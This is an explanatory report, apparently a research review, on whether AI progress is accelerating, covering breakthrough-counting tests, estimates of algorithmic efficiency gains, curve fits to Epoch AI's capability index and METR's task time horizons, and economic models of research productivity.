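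The waves themselves are closer to paradigms. Jin and colleagues see large language models as an extension of deep learning, not the start of a new wave, so their third wave covers everything since 2009. Alexander names four landmarks in the same period. Jin and colleagues calculate that the waves began in 1950, 1967 and 2009, so the gap between starts grew from 17 years to 42, while the gap between midpoints shrank from 36 years to 31. Two gaps are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign that paradigms on this scale arrive every few years.

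### What a sound test needs

As with the milestone lists, a sound test needs a definition of a breakthrough and a way of dating it, both fixed in advance. For example, researchers might count any method that most leading systems used for at least five years, and date it to its first publication. Several raters would then apply the definition to descriptions of discoveries with the dates and names removed. Specialists would still recognise many of the discoveries, so researchers from neighbouring fields might make better raters. The results should include how often the raters agreed.

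The list would also have to be longer than Alexander's. The Laplace test would need about 16 breakthroughs to have a 90% chance of detecting a rate that doubled every twenty years from 1950 to 2026. Lowering the threshold for what counts as a breakthrough to reach that number is acceptable only if the same threshold applies to every decade.

Researchers would also have to account for the growth of the field. Alexander thinks that later discoveries may be harder to make, but that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances roughly constant. Researchers could separate these effects by running the test on researcher-years instead of calendar years. Suppose the number of AI researchers had doubled every ten years since 1950. Half of all research effort would then fall in the last decade, and U for Alexander's list would drop from 1.25 to −0.7. Breakthroughs would have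 become more frequent per year but slightly rarer per researcher, though neither trend would be significant. The calendar-year test is the right one for asking whether breakthroughs are coming more often, and the researcher-year test helps explain why.

Waiting before judging importance would change the result most. If an entry counted only ten years after its date, the period would end in 2016 and only the first three entries on Alexander's list would remain. U would be −0.5, a slight lean towards the earlier years. With backpropagation and LSTM included, U would be zero, because the average date would fall in the middle of the period. All the evidence for acceleration in Alexander's list therefore comes from its last three entries. Under this rule, the transformer would become eligible in 2027, human feedback in 2032 and step-by-step reasoning in 2034.

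## How much of AI's progress came from large breakthroughs

A list of breakthroughs counts the transformer and learning from human feedback as one each, however much each contributed. To compare their contributions, researchers usually measure them in computing power. They define algorithmic progress as the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

Suppose that reaching a certain test score took 10^22 arithmetic operations in 2020 and 3.7 × 10^20 in 2023. The requirement fell 27-fold in three years, which is threefold a year, or by half every 7.6 months. A developer who still used 10^22 operations in 2023 would get a model with an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^23 operations, the number needed to match it with 2020 methods.

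Gains from better methods multiply gains from more computing power, and the product is called growth in effective compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and methods account for 41% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve tenfold a year, their share is 59%.

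### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in standard datasets. They fitted a formula in which performance depends on the model's size, the amount of training text and the date. By their estimate, the computing power that a model needed to predict text equally well fell by half about every 8.4 months, which is a roughly threefold improvement in efficiency each year. The 95% confidence interval for that halving time ran from 4.5 months to 14.3. But the formula can't show whether progress came in jumps, because it assumes that methods improve by the same percentage every year and would spread a sudden advance in 2017 over the whole period.

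*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of abilities. It put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%, and its expected score follows an S-curve as its capability rises. The study's main estimate was sixfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold, while two other methods gave tenfold and twentyfold. Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, reviews the results in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is about tenfold, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

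Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got even higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of 12 capability levels, he measured how fast the minimum computing power used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decrease was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each level was about 60-fold. The individual levels ranged from twofold, based on only two models, to 30,000-fold. A commenter on Scher's post suspected that two models trained with unusually large budgets drove the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests.

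Scher measured catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. These developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, an advantage the first developer lacked. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Catch-up differs from progress at the frontier, which is how much better the best model becomes with a given amount of compute.

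*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over its sample period, while the computing power needed for modest capabilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold. At the frontier, most of the gain in capability came from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in computing power.

The choice of target also affects how important better methods appear. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that they look unimportant when the target is easy, because early models can reach it with a little more computing power. A very hard target might be out of reach for early models at any plausible budget, so better methods get nearly all the credit.

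In order of publication, the central estimates are 3, 6 and 16 to 60. This rise is poor evidence that progress has sped up, because the later studies used different tests and included some gains from training after pretraining, which the first left out. Even so, Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Those estimates rely on models that developers had already trained for other purposes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested which innovations produced the gains. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more computing power it needed. Rescaling the signals before each layer's main calculations rather than after cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.87. A better rule for adjusting the network's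 connections cut it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word positions by 1.44. Changes to the pace of learning during training made less than 5% difference.

These savings don't simply multiply. Separate tests of four components implied that a model with older versions of all four would need 3.55 times as much computing power, but when the researchers tested them together, it needed only 1.33 times as much. The researchers compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in its original car, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

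They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design for processing sequences, at a range of sizes. In both designs, prediction error above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of computing power, C:

transformer error ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM error ∝ C^(−0.067)

To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs computing power proportional to the transformer's raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. If the transformer's computing power grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one.

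Developers also learned to divide a computing budget better between network size and training text. Under the "Kaplan" rules of 2020, a tenfold larger budget meant a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. Under the "Chinchilla" rules of 2022, both grow about 3.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change and extrapolated all the gains to a typical large budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

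| Innovation | Saving in computing power | Doublings | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rules | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| All others included | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The shares are calculated in doublings because the savings multiply. The last group includes mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each word. The researchers credit these networks with a twofold saving.

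The total is very uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. Even if the curves stay fixed at the small end, changing the difference between the two exponents by up to a quarter either way puts the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a total of 6,930-fold from an earlier version of the work. The share from the transformer and the scaling rules varies less. Together they account for 88% of the doublings, compared with 89% in the earlier version, and they remain the majority in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

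The experiments did not test improvements in training data, which could explain part of the gap between their result and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of about 22,000-fold for the same period. If that estimate is right and the whole gap came from small improvements, the transformer's share would drop to 59%.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly by training small models with combinations of the publicly known designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. In their largest training runs, of 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest design by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, again much less than the product of the two factors. The period studied begins after the transformer was introduced, so the result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues'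 finding. It suggests that progress within the transformer paradigm, at least for small models, owes more to the gradual work of collecting and filtering text than to new designs. Patel and Han caution that the main value of the newer designs may have been to make much larger training runs possible, which an experiment on small models would not show.

### One invention, many measured gains

If one innovation becomes more valuable as compute budgets grow, researchers can measure steady algorithmic progress for years without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. At a budget of only 10^16 operations, all the innovations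 in the study together might improve efficiency about 20-fold.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gains from other innovations probably also depend on scale. Some studies put the gain from mixture-of-experts networks at 7-fold or 20-fold rather than twofold, and find that it rises with scale. Training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers also requires that it already gets some answers right, though Forethought acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence on how the gain from this training changes with scale. Ho's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, on some science and mathematics tests. This is well below the transformer's 8.5 doublings, but the comparison is loose because the tests differ and reasoning models cost more to run.

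### Discrete shifts or small steps

People who think AI advances through a few discrete shifts can point to the transformer's share of the gains. They also argue that the best technology of one period often isn't developed from the best of the previous one, just as cars weren't developed by improving horses. In AI, neural networks worked on entirely different principles from hand-designed translation systems, but began to replace them in 2014 and surpassed them within a few years.

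Others think these shifts look like leaps only from outside. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism for relating words to one another, was already improving translation systems three years before the transformer appeared. The transformer combined it with several other ideas, some of them also older. Reasoning models seemed to arrive suddenly in September 2024, but OpenAI reportedly had a prototype by November 2023. Small steps can also add up to a large gain. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations, each of which increased speed by about 14% on average.

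The contest is good evidence about progress within a paradigm but not about how a new paradigm begins, since the participants were refining an existing type of model. The history of attention is more relevant to how paradigms begin. It shows that the transformer had predecessors, but not how much of its advantage they already provided. Gundlach and colleagues compared whole designs and did not divide the 352-fold gain among the transformer's ingredients. The breakthrough dates from 2014 if attention alone accounts for most of that gain, or from 2017 if the gain required the full combination.

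The long record of text prediction shows no obvious jump when the transformer appeared, at most a change in slope. People who think progress comes from small steps also cite this as evidence, but a major breakthrough whose advantage grows with scale could produce the same pattern. On present evidence, the transformer was an abrupt change in design that contributed a lot in total, though its effects on performance came gradually.

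### Inventions that wait for larger budgets

An S-curve in capability may therefore begin years after the invention behind it. Ho suggests that learning from human feedback and training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but became very important for models on the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Such inventions are also hard to recognise early, because a small trial could lead researchers to reject a method that would work better at a larger scale. For example, if the fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM are extended to smaller scales, they cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would be the better design, although this is far outside the range of the experiments.

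The delay also makes it harder to tell whether breakthroughs are accelerating. Suppose that one method, invented in 2015, becomes useful only at 10^23 operations, and another, invented in 2020, only at 10^24. If computing budgets reach the first level in 2022 and grow fivefold a year, they reach the second about 17 months later. Someone watching only what the models can do would see two breakthroughs less than a year and a half apart, although the methods were invented five years apart. Fast-growing budgets can therefore shorten the gaps between leaps in capability even if researchers are not making discoveries any faster.

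If budgets stopped growing, methods of this kind would stop yielding new gains, and past inventions that help only at scales not yet reached would stay unused. Measured algorithmic progress could then slow sharply even if researchers were as inventive as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possible objection that researchers may have concentrated on methods that work at large scale because they expected budgets to grow. With fixed budgets, they might look for other kinds of improvement. There is little evidence from the past decade of how many they would find, because budgets grew throughout.

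## Whether measured AI capabilities have sped up or begun to level off

Researchers can look for acceleration in test results without first deciding which inventions count as breakthroughs. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of capability and ranked the curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit.

### Four measures and eight curves

The broadest of the four measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI also used an index built from mathematics tests, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

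For the mathematics index, Epoch AI put models and questions on one scale, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did with models and tests. It assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, the probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher.

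In the table of the eight curves, y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Steady |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a change of speed, or both |
| Line with at most one bend | Straight before and after the bend | Steady, with one change of speed |
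| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up by a constant amount |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speeds up if p is above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Speeds up by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity at a finite date |

For the time horizon, which enters as a logarithm, an exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

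Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, used it to predict later models' results, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI. The main criterion, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the typical prediction error over the six months after the cutoff. This test penalizes complicated curves more than an ordinary fit does, because a curve that bends to follow random variation in past data usually predicts badly.

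Companies have also been releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress. To account for this, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive record-holders in one version of the data and used a value for every day. As a rough, informal check, it also removed observations one at a time to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

### A jump and a steeper line

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up since 2023. On all three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate precisely.

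Progress on the WeirdML index did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that test and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reward-based training at such conditions. But the index includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change of speed.

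Epoch AI cautions that its three measures that show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming. These fields suit reward-based training because computers can check the answers, and developers have concentrated on them. Epoch AI therefore looked for a speed-up mainly where this new method was likely to produce the largest one.

### One new curve or faster breakthroughs

The two lines describe a single change, which came with the first reasoning models in late 2024. One change cannot show that breakthroughs are arriving more often. Showing that would take a series of changes at shorter and shorter intervals, or a line that keeps getting steeper.

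The ECI's growth has not clearly sped up since. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference may come from the starting date. On Epoch AI's scale, the best score was about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5, and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 14 points a year counting from o1 but 16 from GPT-5, because the index rose relatively slowly in the eight months between those two models.

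Tests in which models must answer without writing out intermediate steps also suggest that the speed-up came from one new S-curve. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long people need to answer the questions that a model answering immediately gets right half the time. This time horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR uses different tasks, so the two horizons are not directly comparable. But if models without written reasoning have improved at a modest and steady rate, most of the speed-up probably came from reasoning.

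The ECI has not flattened in two years, which is compatible with either a single new S-curve or a stack of smaller advances that arrive at regular intervals. A single S-curve should eventually flatten, but its middle is nearly straight, and regular smaller advances also add up to a nearly straight line.

The best evidence for a second speed-up comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the central result that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in speed otherwise. The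 case for continuing acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. A company improves faster while it catches up, even if the best publicly available model does not. METR also attributes most of the current speed-up to AI assistance in research, so the speed-up, even if real, is not evidence that new paradigms are arriving more often.

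### METR's series of time horizons

The time horizon is the measure that people on both sides cite most. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it at METR by timing skilled people on tasks that ranged from small software jobs to research problems lasting about eight hours. METR then estimates how the probability that a model completes a task, p, falls as the human time, t, increases:

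p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model completes 20% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228 (METR, 2026). The table compares the two sets for four models.

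| Model | Released | Horizon on original tasks | Horizon on revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, so progress looked faster although the models were the same. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to keep its old estimates for models from before 2023. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

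Estimates of how long tasks take humans are a large source of error in METR's time horizons, but a smaller one in the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series after allowing for uncertainty in those estimates. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

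An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people. If it had, the long tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR estimated, and time horizons would have grown faster than METR reports.

### A logistic curve through the same data

In a February 2026 paper, Ge, Bastani and Bastani saw signs of a plateau in the same series. They fitted a single logistic curve to the 15 models that set records on METR's original tasks. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow when they published.

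The inflection point also gives the approximate ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its final height there. The longest time horizons around June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

Ge and colleagues got this result partly because they minimised the squared error in minutes. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts the same for every model. In minutes, a 10% error on the latest model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes, counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero would add no more to the squared error than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 3%. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their horizons rose by roughly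 similar numbers of minutes, which produces a nearly straight line that looks like the middle of a logistic curve.

In one two-part model, the curve for base capability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the curve for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Growth on each curve slows towards a plateau after its inflection point.

They also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) in place of the two logistic curves. The table gives each version's average squared error and the square root of that average, which is a typical error in minutes.

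| Model | Average squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model, logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model, splines | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model, exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair. They chose the single logistic curve to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to logarithms and the two-part models were fitted to success and failure on individual tasks. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, while Epoch AI tested its curves on later AI models.

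For these reasons they offered a plausible alternative, not a forecast. They aimed to show that predictions of exponential growth are fragile. They accepted that such growth might continue, and wanted researchers to check later which curves had predicted best. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the same stated aim, despite the firmer wording in its title that capabilities "are not increasing exponentially".

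### What the next models did

Later estimates soon cast doubt on the single logistic curve. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared five days after the last model in the fit, and METR put its horizon at 289 minutes on the original tasks, well above the curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes. The estimate was inconclusive because its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Astral Codex Ten put the fit first in a list of exponentials wrongly taken for sigmoids, because the next model released was far off the curve.

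The change of tasks accounts for some of that gap. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the revised tasks, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the adjusted ceiling was just about compatible with it. The interval was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little evidence of its limits. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

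Claude Mythos Preview left much less room for doubt. In May 2026, METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more, at least three times the adjusted ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use, so METR could not determine how far the model's horizon exceeded 16 hours.

The two-part model's forecasts were also too low, as were those of the exponential it was meant to challenge. Ge and colleagues found that the two gave similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, a doubling every 196 days gives only about six and a half hours by that date. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos had passed that level months earlier, so growth in the first half of 2026 was faster than either model predicted.

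METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested the predicted plateau. It was published in November 2026 and used a new set of tasks, including much longer ones. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a human working week, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. A working week of 40 hours is 12 times the ceiling of the single logistic curve. The two-part model's ceiling is harder to infer, but it was about 13 hours, a third of a working week, if the reasoning part was half complete at six and a half hours and the base part was nearly finished.

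By the autumn of 2026, the time horizon had not levelled off, and its growth had not clearly sped up again. The horizon rose from GPT-5's 214 minutes to Astra's forty hours in 13 months, doubling about every 3.7 months, although the two estimates come from different sets of tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon had been twice that of the previous leader, released only two months before. Lee wondered whether this apparent acceleration was a statistical artefact, and the later data suggest that much of it was.

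### Whether reinforcement learning will run out of room

The cost of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces reasoning models, could still slow progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a large share of computing budgets.

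Suppose, for example, that a developer uses 99 units of computing power for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 100 units to 109. Another tenfold increase raises it to 199, which is still less than double. A third raises it to 1,099, five and a half times as much. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total. The developer can therefore increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only about doubling its total computing power, but it can do this only once.

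Earlier gains would remain after a slowdown of this kind. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. On a logarithmic scale, the series would rise steeply for a while and then run parallel to the old trend at a higher level.

One commenter on the post already saw this shape in METR's 80% horizons, which had risen quickly until o3 and then returned to their earlier slope. The 50% horizons showed no such clear change, and another participant wanted more data before calling it a trend.

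If cheap increases in reinforcement learning drove the growth, growth should have been very fast while they lasted. Greenblatt had thought that reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached 138 minutes on the tasks METR was then using. This shortfall weakens the claim that progress depends on these increases alone, and so weakens the case for a sharp slowdown when they run out.

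The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is almost the same as the 3.5-month pace that the post predicted would end. The slowdown could still come by 2027, as forecast, but there is little sign of it so far. METR also saw no major obstacle in computing power, data or algorithms at Anthropic over the following year, though Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. The post's argument for a slowdown also assumes that no other method will take over. If a new method starts with a tiny share of the budget, its share can again be increased cheaply.

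### Success rates on ordinary work

Most of these results come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are weak at such tasks, but not how fast they are improving, because there are no comparable results for earlier models.

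OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on ordinary research work inside the company rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff may also have changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

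This growth looks slower if the required success rate is 80% rather than 50%. As a rough guide, fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two task lengths puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 or 17, though this estimate is less certain because it lies far outside the data.

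Naam, who allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap depends on whose work is timed, since a specialist may finish in minutes what takes a generally skilled programmer hours.

Readers of METR's chart had already disagreed about its use of a 50% success rate. When the Mythos result appeared, the AI critic Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar for reliable work. He accepted that the 80% chart has the same general shape, at a much lower level.

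### No natural unit

Whatever success rate people choose, they need a unit of capability to say whether progress is speeding up, and nobody has found one equivalent to the metre for length. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

In METR's revised estimates, growth in capability looks very rapid when measured in minutes but fairly steady when measured in doublings, and the data do not establish which scale is right. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew by 106 minutes in under four months, nearly as much as all the progress up to o3, whose horizon was 121 minutes. That increase is about 0.6 doublings, compared with about five between GPT-4 and o3.

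Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon may reflect the same progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 to 16 ECI points a year, the horizon would double about three times a year, or once every four months.

The spacing of ECI points also depends on an assumption, though they look more neutral than hours. The mathematics index uses a formula similar to the ECI's, in which going from 50% to 73% on a test counts as the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped formula could rank the models in the same order but space them differently.

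A sudden break in speed depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual bend does. Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year until some date and by 15 a year afterwards. Stretching the scale threefold around the level where the break occurs makes the rates 18 and 45, and the second is still two and a half times the first. Any smooth change of scale preserves this ratio close to the break. But it can remove a gradual bend, as when taking a logarithm turns an exponential into a straight line. Epoch AI's finding of a break in 2024 therefore depends less on the choice of scale than any choice among its smoothly bending curves.

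But combining different tests into one scale may create a false speed-up. METR's series combines 66 very short tasks with sets of much longer ones, and the ECI combines older benchmarks with newer ones that often require reasoning. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the older ones, a steadily improving model will seem to speed up as it passes from one group to the other. Both measures could show the same false speed-up if this transition happens at about the same level of capability. WeirdML is a single benchmark without such a transition, and its index did not speed up. That fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained models for its unusual conditions, but it also fits a false speed-up in the other measures.

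## Research effort, harder problems and AI that does research

Economists usually explain the pace of innovation by two opposing forces, research effort and the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. AI systems that do research add to that effort, and in 2026 the leading developers began to publish figures on how much of their research these systems already do.

### The idea-production equation

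The standard equation comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, L is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge grows. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of c × L^λ / A^β. A fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing exponentially if β is zero, but if β is positive, the percentage growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates.

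In the invented example below, λ and β are both 1, and each researcher adds 0.01 units of knowledge a year. One field doubles its staff every year, while the other always has 100 researchers.

| Year | Researchers, growing field | Knowledge | Growth over next year | Knowledge with 100 researchers | Growth over next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 50% |
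| 2 | 400 | 4 | 100% | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 100% | 4 | 25% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 16 | 100% | 5 | 20% |

The growing field ends up with sixteen times as many researchers as it started with, but its knowledge still grows at exactly the same rate. If a breakthrough comes each time knowledge rises eightfold, the growing field has one every three years, while the fixed field has its first after seven years and its second 56 years later.

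If the staff tripled every year instead of doubling, growth would rise from 100% a year towards 200% and level off there. Breakthroughs would come more often, but the gaps between them would stop shrinking. The gaps would keep shrinking only if the growth rate of research effort kept rising or ideas stopped getting harder to find.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the second force. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In their best-known case, computer chips, doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period they studied as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins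 fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, reported that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity across the American economy falls by about 5% a year, so the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. A 2020 follow-up, cited by the blog Nintil, found the same pattern outside the United States.

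The chip figures help explain why Burg and Ausubel found that the gaps between waves of chip density did not shorten. Research effort grew enormously over much the same period, but the work also became harder, which offset the increase.

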